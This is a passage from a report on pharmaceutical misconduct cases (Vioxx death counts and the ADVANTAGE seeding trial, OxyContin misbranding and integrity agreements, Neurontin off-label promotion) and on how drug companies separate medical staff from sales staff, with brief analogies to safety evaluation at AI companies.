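Merck already had results from other placebo-controlled trials, which tested whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Protocol 091 enrolled 692 people with the disease, and protocol 078 enrolled 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compares the deaths that Merck counted internally with those it reported to the FDA and those it published.

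Trial researchers can count deaths in two main ways. An on-treatment analysis includes only deaths that occur while people are taking the drug or shortly after stopping it. An intention-to-treat analysis follows everyone to the end of the trial, including those who stopped taking the drug. If someone feels ill, stops the drug and dies two months later, only the intention-to-treat analysis includes that death.

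| Account of the two trials | Deaths on Vioxx | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 | 12 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 | 17 |
| Published papers, deaths during or soon after treatment | 33 | 17 |
| Kronmal's analysis of the complete data | 57 | 29 |

Each group had a little over 1,000 people. In the April intention-to-treat analysis, a Merck statistician found that people on Vioxx were dying at about three times the rate of people on placebo (hazard ratio 2.99, confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77). Three months later, Merck told the FDA that its review of the deaths did not identify a specific increased risk.

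The counting rules explain much of the difference. For protocol 091, the July report included deaths up to three months after the trial, which added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo to the April count. For protocol 078, it included only deaths on treatment or within 14 days, which removed six deaths on Vioxx and none on placebo. A company could defend either rule, but Merck used a longer window in one trial and a shorter one in the other, and both choices narrowed the gap between Vioxx and placebo deaths.

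Psaty and Kronmal accept that an on-treatment count can be more sensitive to harms that occur while people are taking a drug, but the analysis plan for these trials was intention-to-treat. The two methods also gave similar results in Merck's slides for a November 2001 meeting, which covered these two trials and a third that had stopped early. The slides put the risk of death at 2.43 times the placebo rate by the on-treatment count and 2.56 times by intention to treat.

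The FDA still noticed the excess deaths in protocol 091. In December 2001 it asked whether the ethics boards and the safety monitoring board for protocol 078 knew about them. Merck answered that there was no safety monitoring board. It said it had not told the ethics boards because it saw no safety issue and thought the differences were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Protocol 078 continued for about two more years, during which 20 more people taking Vioxx and 12 more taking placebo died. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment.

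The published papers, from 2004 and 2005, reported the deaths. The second included 22 that occurred after people had stopped treatment, 17 of them in the Vioxx group. But neither paper included a statistical test of the difference in deaths between the groups, and both concluded that patients generally tolerated Vioxx well. This is a clear case of softening, since a careful reader could have done the missing calculation.

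Kronmal had worked as a paid expert for people suing Merck, which is a reason for caution. His paid work does not explain the main finding, because Merck's own statistician calculated a higher hazard ratio than Kronmal's 2.13. Psaty and Kronmal do not report that sales staff helped choose the counting rules. If sales staff had no part in that choice, a policy keeping them away from the company's scientists would not have changed the rules.

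### Marketing inside the research

Marketing staff may have been involved from the start in another trial, ADVANTAGE, which compared how well people with osteoarthritis tolerated Vioxx and naproxen. In *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008) studied Merck documents from two lawsuits and concluded that ADVANTAGE was a seeding trial, a study that appears to answer a scientific question but mainly serves marketing. Doctors matter more than patients in such a trial because a doctor who has tried a new drug in a study may keep prescribing it.

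According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, Hill and colleagues found that Merck's marketing division designed the ADVANTAGE trial and collected, analyzed and distributed its data, and that Merck hid the division's role from the participants, the doctors and the ethics boards. After Vioxx was approved, the company tracked how many prescriptions the participating doctors wrote for it and for a competitor. *Bad seed?*, a news report on Hill's study, reports that Merck aimed for only about six patients per doctor and quotes a marketing employee who wrote that ADVANTAGE might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that in our internal documents".

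Merck rejected this account. In a statement that The Skeptic's Dictionary reproduces, the company said that a scientific department had designed, run and analysed ADVANTAGE. The department was in Medical and Scientific Affairs, which was separate from marketing, though both were part of Merck's US Human Health organization. MM+M reported that Jonathan Edelman, a Merck head of scientific affairs, accused Hill and colleagues of deliberately blurring the distinction between the scientific department and marketing. Merck also pointed out that ADVANTAGE was a randomized, double-blind trial, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug.

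These accounts conflict on who analysed the data, and the organization chart alone doesn't show which is right. They agree more about the trial's purpose. A company can run a properly randomized trial because its marketing department wants several hundred doctors to try the product. Edward Scolnick, who headed research at Merck, seems to have thought such trials existed. The Los Angeles Times (2008) quotes an internal message in which he called marketing studies "wasteful" and "extremely dangerous". He objected partly because their findings could attract the FDA's attention, so he was not arguing only for better science.

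The ADVANTAGE paper omitted the deaths of some participants, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine. The ADVANTAGE paper's first author, the academic Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, written the first draft, and then sent it over for editing. Asked about one death that Merck staff had debated among themselves, Lisse said, "I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me."

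In a 2008 study of authorship in the Vioxx documents, Joseph Ross and colleagues found other instances of this arrangement. Merck employees or hired writers prepared trial reports and then recruited academics as authors. For review articles, which summarize research for doctors, marketing employees planned the papers and paid outside companies to write them.

The drug industry's firewalls govern who talks to doctors about the evidence, which is too late to prevent this kind of problem. If marketing staff have helped decide which trial to run or which article to commission, even an honest medical department will pass on evidence that sales interests have already shaped. The same problem would arise at an AI company if a product team chose which safety evaluations to run, even if the evaluators were free to describe the results.

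### Merck's defence and the settlements

Merck denied acting improperly. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, a letter on the company's behalf, Heinley (2006) called its marketing "balanced and accurate" and pointed out that many patients had no good alternative to the drug. Merck's board had also commissioned an investigation by John Martin, a former federal judge then working at a law firm. According to *In re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation* (2007), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, Martin had 14 lawyers, 20 months, and access to employees and millions of pages of documents. The investigation cost Merck about $22 million.

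The 1,700-page Martin report found that management had "acted with integrity", according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006). Pharmaceutical Executive's *Merck Did Nothing Wrong, Martin Report Says* noted that most of the report's criticism was of the sales force. William Bowen, the director who led the board's committee, said that the company had no effect on the conclusions. Jay Gould, a securities lawyer who was not involved in the litigation, said in the Los Angeles Times's *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* that lawyers in Martin's position are not paid to be impartial.

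Martin had access to Merck's employees and documents that few outside critics could match. But the question was narrow. Bowen said the board mainly wanted to know whether senior people had knowingly put patients at risk. If Moore and colleagues are right that most professionals do not notice their own bias, the answer could be no even if nearly every choice about the data had favoured the drug. Merck's managers may well have believed in the naproxen theory. Readers also could not fully check Martin's reasoning, because the court let the drafts and interview notes stay confidential. The judge added that the people suing Merck had access to the same employees and documents.

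Juries disagreed about the evidence. By September 2006, Merck had won four trials and lost four, and it faced more than 14,200 lawsuits. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American injury claims, without admitting fault.

In 2011, Merck agreed to pay $950 million in a settlement with the government, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*. About $322 million was a criminal fine for promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The remaining $628 million settled civil claims, including allegations that Merck's representatives had misled doctors about the drug's heart safety. These remained allegations, and Merck's guilty plea did not cover them. Merck also signed a corporate integrity agreement, a compliance contract with the government.

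### What the court papers can prove

The Vioxx documents are strongest as evidence of when things happened. The July 2000 memo shows that two authors knew about the missing heart attacks while they could still revise their paper. Without the lawsuits, the journal's editors would probably have gone on believing that the two did not know in time. The documents are also good evidence of what managers told their staff to do.

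The records are much weaker evidence of motive. The April 2001 analysis proves that a Merck statistician had calculated a threefold difference in deaths, but not why the July report used other counts. Someone who wanted to hide the deaths could have chosen those counts, but so could someone who sincerely thought the deaths were a coincidence and found the more reassuring method more sensible.

Lawyers also choose which documents to look for and which to use in court. Edelman complained that Hill and colleagues had relied on a limited selection, and people outside the litigation cannot easily tell whether the missing documents would change the conclusions. The selection can also work in Merck's favour. Kronmal had read confidential company documents as an expert witness but could not use them in his article with Psaty.

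Waxman's committee received no documents from Pfizer, which sold competing drugs, so Waxman could not judge whether Merck behaved better or worse than other companies. To find out how common such conduct was, researchers have had to use other methods, such as comparing large numbers of registered trials with the papers companies published.

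## OxyContin in the court records

Purdue Pharma's sales staff told doctors that its painkiller OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids, though the company had no clinical study showing this. A related company, Purdue Frederick, admitted this in 2007 when it pleaded guilty to misbranding, the crime of selling a drug with false or misleading labelling. The *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia, gives the fullest account. Prosecutors and the company both signed it, so it is hard to dismiss as one side's selection of documents. But they also negotiated it, and it mostly refers to "certain supervisors and employees" without naming them.

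### The sentence in the label

OxyContin is a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone that patients take every 12 hours. Purdue's December 1994 application for approval included trials showing that the tablet was as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone taken every six hours, but did not claim that it was safer. An FDA reviewer agreed in October 1995 that the two were equivalent and wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." A second FDA review found no significant advantage except less frequent dosing, and advised taking care to limit competitive promotion.

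Even so, the label that the FDA approved that December said delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", meaning how likely people are to misuse it. The sentence cited no study and didn't say who held this belief. The idea was plausible for tablets swallowed whole, since a drug that enters the blood slowly should give less of a rush. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* explains that crushing a tablet releases 12 hours' worth of oxycodone at once.

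The agreed facts do not show how the sentence got into the label. According to *Telling the story of the opioid crisis*, an article about a television drama on the case, suspicion later fell on Curtis Wright, an FDA official who played an important part in the approval and joined Purdue as a medical affairs director about two years after the launch. His later job does not prove that he had favoured the company, and the FDA's written reviews had warned against claims of superiority.

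Purdue's commercial interest in the label sentence is easier to document. In early 1995 it held focus groups with 40 doctors, some of whom called the potential for abuse the drug's "biggest negative", so the company knew which doubt its sales force would have to overcome. After the launch, supervisors told representatives to use the label sentence, and some representatives told doctors it meant OxyContin gave no "buzz", was less addictive, and could "weed out" addicts.

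By March 2000, staff in several parts of Purdue had received reports of people abusing and diverting OxyContin. That November, the company amended the sentence saying that delayed absorption was believed to reduce abuse liability, adding the words "when used properly for the management of pain". Representatives kept using the claim, although the added words made it nearly meaningless because people who abuse a drug are not using it properly.

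### A five-sentence letter

Writers who wanted evidence that pain patients rarely become addicted often cited a letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. The five-sentence letter reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 patients on short hospital stays, about a third of whom had received opioids. David Juurlink, a drug safety researcher, told CBS News that hospital databases were very limited in 1980 and that doctors may have discovered other cases after patients went home. Doctors could not use the letter to predict what would happen to someone who took opioids for back pain for a year.

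In 2017 Leung, Juurlink and colleagues traced citations of the letter since 1980, and two reviewers judged each one separately. They found 608, as Becker noted in a *BMJ* editorial. Most used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81 percent (about 490) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* gives examples. A 1998 paper described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". A 1994 paper assumed that the letter was about cancer pain, and one from 2001 contrasted anecdotes with "solid data on the low risk of addiction".

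An author who copied the reference from an earlier article could pass on the error without meaning to mislead. Juurlink called the letter the main piece of literature that helped opioid makers persuade doctors not to worry about addiction. That may be right, but the study counted papers, not prescriptions that resulted from the letter. Purdue's agreed facts do not mention the letter. Jick came to regret its influence, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*, and the journal has added an editor's note to the letter.

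### What representatives learned to say

Purdue's claims were about its own product, and its files contradicted several of them.

| What some representatives told doctors | What Purdue had |
|---|---|
| OxyContin is less addictive than other opioids. | No clinical study showing this |
| It is harder to extract the oxycodone for injection. | A company study that extracted about 68 percent of the oxycodone from a 10 mg tablet |
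| Blood levels are steadier, so there is less euphoria and less abuse. | An FDA review that expected similar opioid effects from OxyContin and ordinary oxycodone |
| Patients on low doses can stop suddenly without withdrawal. | Lists of 8, and later 11, patients with possible withdrawal symptoms in the study behind the claim |

Purdue revived the blood-level claim after the FDA had questioned it. In October 1995, the company sent the agency draft launch material promising fewer "peaks and valleys" than ordinary oxycodone. Its graph showed OxyContin on a logarithmic scale, which tends to flatten swings. The FDA's advertising reviewers suggested plotting both drugs so that readers could check the comparison, but Purdue deleted the claim instead. Three years later, a pharmacist working for Purdue taught the claim to all the district sales managers, using a graph that was not based on the trial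 data. From 1999, some new representatives drew their own false graphs during training at headquarters, which the FDA did not attend, and some showed similar graphs to doctors.

The withdrawal claim started from a study in which people with osteoarthritis took planned breaks from OxyContin. Purdue told the FDA in 1997 that no investigator had recorded "withdrawal syndrome" during the breaks, but also that 28 patients (26 percent) had symptoms, which included nervousness and insomnia. In February 1999, staff at a British affiliate listed eight patients in the study who might have had withdrawal. They accepted that some of the symptoms could have been returning pain, but thought it "safer to over report, than under report this potential problem".

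Purdue staff then helped to draft a journal article that did the opposite. It appeared in March 2000, repeated that nobody had reported withdrawal syndrome during the breaks, and concluded that patients taking less than 60 mg a day could stop without tapering. In May, Purdue's Medical Services department told supervisors about a patient who could not stop taking 20 mg a day without withdrawal symptoms, and said it had received at least three calls about such problems in two days. Less than six weeks later, Purdue sent the article to its entire sales force with a "marketing tip" that repeated the conclusion.

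In February 2001, another internal review found 11 patients with possible withdrawal. An employee asked a supervisor whether to write up the data or whether that would "add to the current negative press". The supervisor advised against writing it up. Between that review and the end of June, Purdue gave its representatives 10,615 more copies of the article.

The oxycodone paper remains in the literature without a correction and has been cited 247 times, according to Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won’t retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no ‘falsification’*. The journal, now called *JAMA Internal Medicine*, refused to retract it in 2026, and a spokesperson said the editors had seen no evidence of fabrication or falsification. Roy Fleischmann, a co-author, had told a grand jury that he had not received all the relevant information. He at first supported retraction but later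 called the manuscript completely accurate.

The editors may be right about the wording. If investigators wrote down "insomnia" and "nervousness", a paper can truthfully report that no investigator recorded withdrawal syndrome. But readers also needed to know that Purdue's affiliate had reviewed the same records a year before publication and found eight possible cases.

Purdue also benefited from a mistake it had not started, the belief among many doctors that oxycodone was weaker than morphine. In May 1997, supervisors and employees who knew about this belief decided not to do anything that might change it.

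### Who knew, and how far the claims spread

Several groups of staff, including Medical Services, the British affiliate and the employees who reviewed the trial data, had part of the evidence. What top management knew is less clear. Purdue's president, Michael Friedman, its chief legal officer, Howard Udell, and its former chief medical officer, Paul Goldenheim, pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, which required only that they had the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the misbranding. They did not agree that they had personally known all the facts.

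Purdue's false claims continued for five and a half years, even though a senior executive, Goldenheim, ran medical and scientific affairs for much of that period.

*Harmful Marketing* reports figures on the scale of OxyContin's promotion from a 2009 study by the physician Art Van Zee. Purdue expanded its sales force from 318 to 671 representatives and its list of target doctors from 33,000 to 94,000. Representatives earned an average salary of $55,000, plus annual bonuses of $15,000 to $240,000. The largest bonus was more than four times the average salary, so a representative who raised doubts about addiction could lose a great deal. OxyContin brought in about $2.8 billion between January 1996 and June 2001.

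### The 2007 integrity agreement

Purdue Frederick and the three executives agreed to pay about $634.5 million, according to *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007), an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the US health department, reported that Purdue Frederick was excluded from federal health programmes for 25 years. Purdue Pharma, which went on selling OxyContin, signed a five-year corporate integrity agreement instead.

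The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* required Purdue to keep a compliance officer in senior management who reported to the board at least quarterly and did not answer to the general counsel or chief financial officer. Purdue had to design sales pay so that bonuses would not encourage improper promotion. Medical Services, regulatory staff and lawyers all had to review promotional material. Only medical staff could answer questions about unapproved uses, and they had to log each doctor's inquiry and, if known, the representative involved.

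These rules addressed much of what had gone wrong before 2001. The checks on them were thinner:

- At least twice a year, the compliance officer or a deputy read a random 75 inquiries that sales visits had generated on sensitive subjects such as addiction, looking for signs that a representative had made improper claims.
- District managers accompanied each representative for at least five days a year. That is roughly 2 percent of working days, and the representative knew which days they were. In 1998, Purdue had used the false graph to train its district managers.
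- An outside firm reviewed Purdue's promotional systems and a set of its transactions. Purdue hired the firm, which certified its own independence.

Purdue chose its own auditor, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The inspector general could repeat a review at Purdue's expense, visit its offices and interview staff who consented. The penalty for several kinds of failure was $2,500 a day, or about $900,000 a year. Purdue's net OxyContin sales in 2006 were $694 million.

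### The second guilty plea

In October 2020, Purdue agreed to plead guilty to three more felonies. According to the admitted facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P* (2020), the first conspiracy lasted from about May 2007, the month prosecutors announced the earlier plea, to about March 2017. It therefore continued throughout the integrity agreement and for years afterwards.

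Purdue had a system to spot doctors who might be supplying drug abusers. From 2002, staff had to report signs such as long lines of patients or very brief appointments. Senior employees read the reports, decided whether representatives should stop visiting, and put the doctors to avoid on a list called "Region Zero". But when Purdue gave the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sales data to support its production quota, it did not disclose that Region Zero prescribers had written more than 1.4 million of the OxyContin prescriptions. Purdue also admitted failures involving more than 100 prescribers, including not giving the DEA complete information about them and continuing sales visits when it had grounds to end them.

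Purdue's own staff had found the problem, and the company then kept the finding from the regulator. The integrity agreement's sampled inquiries and accompanied visits were poorly suited to catching the problem because they tested what representatives said about OxyContin, and a representative could describe the drug accurately to a doctor who should not have been getting a visit.

The agreement covered speaker payments more directly, requiring policies to keep them lawful. Purdue nevertheless admitted to a conspiracy, starting around June 2009, to pay two prescribers partly to get them to write more prescriptions. The third felony came after the agreement had ended. In 2016 Purdue paid Practice Fusion, an electronic health records company, $959,700 for services including an alert that would look like a clinical reminder and prompt doctors to assess pain. The money came from Purdue's marketing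 budget, and an internal form listed the objective as increasing opioid prescriptions.

The admitted facts don't include what the compliance officer and the outside reviewers reported, so the reviewers could have missed the conduct, or seen parts of it and accepted them. The agreement may also have done some good, since none of the three felonies in the 2020 plea involved telling doctors that OxyContin was less addictive. But a plea is not a full list of what happened. The government made further allegations in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, and Purdue denied them except for what it admitted in the criminal case.

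### The replies and the settlement

In a 2007 statement, Purdue blamed "some employees" for claims that were inconsistent with the approved prescribing information, Pharmaceutical Executive reported. This explanation was incomplete, because the approved information included the sentence that representatives had exaggerated. The company accepted responsibility and described six years of changes to its training, compliance and monitoring, according to MM+M's *Purdue Pharma, top execs plead guilty to misleading marketing of OxyContin*.

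At Purdue Pharma's sentencing in April 2026, board chairman Steve Miller apologised "for everything they did". *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026) reported that the judge called the conduct a "purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme". Prosecutors in that case charged only the company, not its employees or owners. The penalties totalled $8.3 billion, but the federal government agreed to collect only $225 million so that more could go to states, tribes and others who had sued.

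The Sackler family, which owned Purdue, received about $10.7 billion from the company between 2008 and 2018. The family says nearly half of this went to taxes for the business. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have shielded family members from lawsuits, according to the Associated Press' *The Supreme Court just rejected a deal with the maker of OxyContin* (2024). The replacement settlement protects them only from lawsuits by people and governments that accept it. According to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of Plan Effectiveness* (2026), it took effect on May 1, 2026. Purdue ceased operations that day, and a nonprofit successor, Knoa Pharma, took over.

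The Sacklers are to pay $6.5 billion to $7 billion, including $1.5 billion paid on the first day, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*. Individual victims can expect roughly $8,000 to $16,000 each. In October, a judge refused to halt the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, which will help fund the settlement, according to Colliander's *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (2026). Millions of internal Purdue documents are also to become public, so researchers may eventually learn more about who knew what.

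### A claim with no study behind it

Merck's trials recorded heart attacks and deaths, so someone with the full data could redo its calculations, as Kronmal did. Purdue's withdrawal data could also have been reanalysed, and an independent medical department might have got them published. But Purdue had no trial showing that OxyContin was less addictive, so nobody could have corrected its main claim about addiction by reanalysing one. There was also no finding on addiction to protect by keeping sales staff away from the scientists.

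The integrity agreement might not have stopped the label sentence either. Under the agreement, a medical statement counted as "fair and accurate" if the approved labelling permitted it, even without substantial evidence, and the FDA had approved this sentence. An AI company could make the same kind of claim by announcing that a safeguard "is expected to" prevent misuse before anyone has tried to break it. To prevent that, someone outside the sales team would need the authority to ask for the test and to remove the claim if no test had been done.

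## How drug companies separate medical staff from sales staff

Large drug companies usually have a medical affairs department, whose job is to answer scientific questions about the company's products, not to sell them. Some of its staff, called medical liaisons, visit doctors much as sales representatives do. Separating the two groups should mean that a doctor with a scientific question gets the answer from someone who gains nothing by slanting it. American companies separated them largely to avoid fraud charges, and in one of the best-known fraud cases, medical liaisons were acting as salespeople.

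### Selling Neurontin through medical liaisons

In December 1993 the FDA approved Neurontin (gabapentin) only as an add-on treatment for epileptic seizures. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other, "off-label" uses, but the law restricts companies from promoting them. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million to Resolve Criminal & Civil Health Care* (2004), the Parke-Davis division of Warner-Lambert promoted Neurontin for migraine, pain, attention deficit disorder and several other conditions. It also promoted the drug for bipolar disorder, although a study had found that a placebo worked at least as well.

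David Franklin, a biologist, worked for Parke-Davis as a medical liaison for about five months in 1996. That August he sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. *U.S. ex rel. Franklin v. Parke-Davis* (2001), a ruling by the federal district court in Massachusetts, sets out his allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. Liaisons ordinarily belong to a company's research side, but Franklin alleged that Parke-Davis used its liaisons only for sales. He alleged that the company told them to exaggerate the evidence, pose as researchers, and say that doctors could prescribe up to 4,800 mg a day, when the approved maximum was 1,800 mg, and that it encouraged them to avoid leaving a paper trail.

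According to MM+M's *Neurontin whistleblower case reveals off-label promo*, Franklin's training had covered the FDA's ban on off-label promotion, but a company executive then reportedly told him to sell Neurontin for unapproved uses. Parke-Davis had given its medical staff a separate job title and taught them the rules, but neither measure prevented this, apparently because the liaisons answered to people who wanted sales.

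The case stayed under seal until December 1999. In May 2004 Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty to two felonies and pay $430 million, including a $240 million criminal fine. Franklin received about $24.6 million. The Department of Justice listed the liaisons among the company's tactics and said they often falsely presented themselves as experts in a particular disease. It also reported that Neurontin sales to the Department of Veterans Affairs rose from $287,000 in 1994 to $43.2 million in 2002. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because the drug only went on sale in February 1994.

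Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, after the conduct covered by the criminal charges. The plea did not bar Pfizer from government health programmes, according to California Healthline's *Pfizer Agrees To Settle Neurontin Whistleblower Lawsuit for $430 Million*, but the company had to accept a corporate integrity agreement.

### The 2003 guidance and the integrity agreements

A year before the plea, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *OIG Compliance Program Guidance for Pharmaceutical Manufacturers* (2003) advised companies to separate some of these functions. The guidance is voluntary and draws on the office's past and ongoing fraud investigations. Much of it concerns kickbacks, which are payments meant to win business from federal health programmes. A payment to a doctor can be illegal even if it also has a legitimate purpose, such as education, so companies had good reason to keep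 marketing staff away from decisions about such payments.

The guidance advised companies to separate grant-making from sales and marketing, and to keep marketing out of the award of research contracts. It listed signs of a questionable study, such as marketers having started it or the company's scientists never having reviewed it. If Hill and colleagues are right that Merck's marketing division designed the ADVANTAGE trial of Vioxx, that trial would have shown at least one of these signs.

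Companies responded quickly. *Operationalizing the Guidance* (Bentivoglio, 2003), a law firm's presentation from September of that year, said that most major drug companies had begun a comprehensive review of their sales and marketing practices. Staff of the Senate Finance Committee later found that companies had used educational grants to expand the market for their drugs. Based on the companies' own answers, the staff also found that companies had since taken steps to separate these grants from marketing.

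Integrity agreements turned parts of this advice into obligations for individual companies. *When Two Worlds Collide* (Horton, 2016) traces their standard use in health fraud settlements to the early 1990s. They typically last five years and require training, regular audits and independent oversight, according to *Medical Governance and Compliance in the Pharmaceutical and MedTech Industries* (Laybourne, Lloyd and Gillespie, 2024), a paper from the medical affairs profession's own society. Laybourne and colleagues credit the agreements with making further violations less likely. That may be true of many companies, but Purdue committed new crimes while its agreement was in force, and Pfizer, which had signed one in 2004, had to sign another in 2009. Pfizer's 2004 agreement required it to prevent and detect improper conduct, but the trade publication Pink Sheet (2004) pointed out that nobody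 had clearly defined "improper" promotion.

No US law or regulation expressly requires drug companies to separate medical affairs from sales and marketing, as Law360's *Reexamining Biopharma Medical-Commercial Separation* (2022) explains. Companies adopted the practice to reduce their legal risk under the laws on kickbacks and on promoting drugs for unapproved uses. These laws mainly cover what companies tell and pay doctors, not which studies they run or publish.

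### The parts of the firewall

Companies differ in the details, but a full firewall has seven parts.

Medical staff report to a senior doctor or scientist instead of the head of sales. Both reporting lines eventually lead to the same manager, usually the chief executive or someone more junior. The more junior that shared manager is, the sooner a disagreement between medical and sales staff reaches someone with a sales target.

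Drug companies do not tie the pay of medical staff to how many prescriptions doctors write. The inspector general leaves this decision to companies, but its guidance tells them to review how they pay sales agents and consider whether an agent is a "white coat" marketer with unusual influence over doctors. A liaison who earned a commission would fit that description. Removing the commission only partly solves the problem, because medical staff may still own company shares, and the agents in Moore and colleagues' valuation experiments were biased even when paid a flat fee.

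When a doctor asks a sales representative about an unapproved use, the representative passes the question to medical staff. The question has to be unsolicited, meaning nobody at the company prompted it. The FDA published draft guidance on such questions in 2011 and still had not finalized it when it issued *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025).

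Marketing staff have no say in grants for medical education. The inspector general recommends awarding them by objective criteria that do not depend on how much of the company's product an applicant buys, and says the company should not control the speaker or the content. But Warner-Lambert, in promoting its drug Neurontin, helped choose the topics and speakers for supposedly independent events. At least once, when a speaker planned to make unfavourable remarks, the company planted people in the audience to ask questions that would bring out the drug's benefits.

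Medical, legal and regulatory staff review promotional text before sales representatives can use it. The medical reviewer checks each claim against the studies, the regulatory reviewer checks it against the approved label, and the lawyer looks for legal risk. The firewall deliberately brings medical and sales staff together here, but it gives medical staff more power. They can block a sales brochure, while sales staff should not be able to block a scientific letter. The review is weakest when the label is wrong, as OxyContin's was.

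A publication committee decides which studies the company will write up, who will write them and when. If marketing staff sit on it, they can delay an unwelcome paper without editing it. No US regulation required companies to publish all their research findings, according to *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, a study of documents from the Neurontin lawsuits. A committee of only scientists could therefore still leave a failed trial unpublished.

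The compliance officer, who checks whether everyone follows these rules, does not report to the company's top lawyer. The inspector general's guidance generally advises against putting compliance under the general counsel or the chief financial officer, so that each can check the other. Pfizer's 2009 agreement required the compliance officer to report to the chief executive and left the general counsel almost no role in compliance.

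The hospital company Tenet Healthcare shows why the government wanted these roles separated. Christi Sulzbach was both its general counsel, who defended it against fraud claims, and its chief compliance officer, who was supposed to find and report fraud. The government sued Sulzbach for allegedly failing to report violations, but a court dismissed the case because the government had filed too late. Many lawyers dislike the separation. Horton quotes critics who call it an intrusion that denies a company its right to counsel, and an American Bar Association task force wanted the general counsel to have primary responsibility for compliance. In a 2014 survey covering several industries, the top lawyer had overall responsibility for compliance at 8 percent of organisations. At another 18 percent, the person with that responsibility reported to the top lawyer.

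### One doctor's question

In a hypothetical case, a doctor asks a sales representative whether an epilepsy drug might help a patient whose nerve pain has not responded to any approved treatment. The company has run three trials of the drug for nerve pain. Only one found a benefit, and only that one has appeared in a journal. Procedures for handling such questions vary between companies.

If a doctor asks a sales representative about using a drug for nerve pain, the representative replies that the FDA has not approved the drug for that use and offers to pass the question on. The representative records the question on a form in the doctor's own words, and the doctor confirms that they raised the subject. The form goes to the medical information team in medical affairs without passing through a sales manager.

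Someone on that team checks that the doctor's question is specific and unprompted. This is hard to judge from one form, but 40 forms with nearly identical wording from one representative's territory would suggest that the representative was prompting doctors to ask.

A pharmacist or scientist then prepares the reply, often starting from a standard letter that medical reviewers have approved. A good letter explains that the use is unapproved, summarises all three trials and describes the known risks. The team sends it straight to the doctor. If the doctor wants to discuss it, a medical liaison calls or visits without the representative. The team logs the exchange, and compliance staff later read a sample of the log.

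The doctor could get a misleading answer even if everyone in this process follows the rules. If company policy allows the letter to cite only published studies, the publication committee's earlier decisions will have shaped the answer, and the doctor will read about the one successful trial but not the two failures. The medical team can also slant the answer, as Merck's did with Vioxx. If the doctor then prescribes the drug for nerve pain, the sale may still count towards the representative's bonus.

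### How companies practise it now

In October 2025 two lawyers polled the audience during their session at an industry conference on ethics and compliance. Porzio, Bromberg & Newman's *Medical/Commercial Activities and Interactions* (2025) reports that 63 percent of respondents said their organisation kept medical affairs and commercial functions completely separate. The other 37 percent said field staff were separate but some senior roles overlapped. The law firm does not say how many people answered, and it calls the results "not scientific". Respondents were describing their own employers, and people who attend a compliance conference probably work for companies that take compliance more seriously than most.

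"Complete separation" also does not seem to rule out joint meetings. In the same poll, 76 percent said that medical and commercial staff could meet jointly with insurers and other organisations that pay for drugs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 39 percent reported both complete separation and joint meetings. Most companies that allow joint meetings have rules for them. At 20 percent of organisations, commercial staff must leave the room when the discussion turns to unapproved products, and at 56 percent they can stay but take only a limited part. The FDA's advice on these conversations is still changing, and in June 2026 it revised its draft guidance on what companies can tell payers about the economics of their products (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA updates manufacturer communications guidance to emphasize application to devices*).

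Companies disagree more about who may share information on unapproved uses without being asked. In the poll, 58 percent allowed only medical staff to send out such material from third parties, 29 percent also let commercial staff do it, and 13 percent did not send it out. When the company had written some of the material itself, only about 13 percent let commercial staff distribute it.

If a company follows the FDA's 2025 guidance, it can give doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines or textbook material about an unapproved use, along with its own presentation of the findings, and the FDA will not treat that alone as evidence of illegal promotion. The studies must be scientifically sound. The company should state that the FDA has not approved the use, name any authors it employed or paid, and describe the studies' limitations and any sound studies that reached a different conclusion.

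The FDA guidance does more to separate promotion from information on unapproved uses than to separate the staff who deliver them. The FDA recommends different web pages, emails and areas of a conference booth for each, because doctors who see the two together may assume that the FDA has approved all the uses. But the guidance does not say which department should deliver the information on unapproved uses, so one employee could apparently present both in a single visit if the materials were separate. The FDA recommends special training for employees who deliver this information, who should be able to answer questions or pass them to someone better qualified, such as a member of the medical department. The FDA marked the guidance "not for current implementation" until the White House budget office decided on its information requirements.

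### Too weak or too strict

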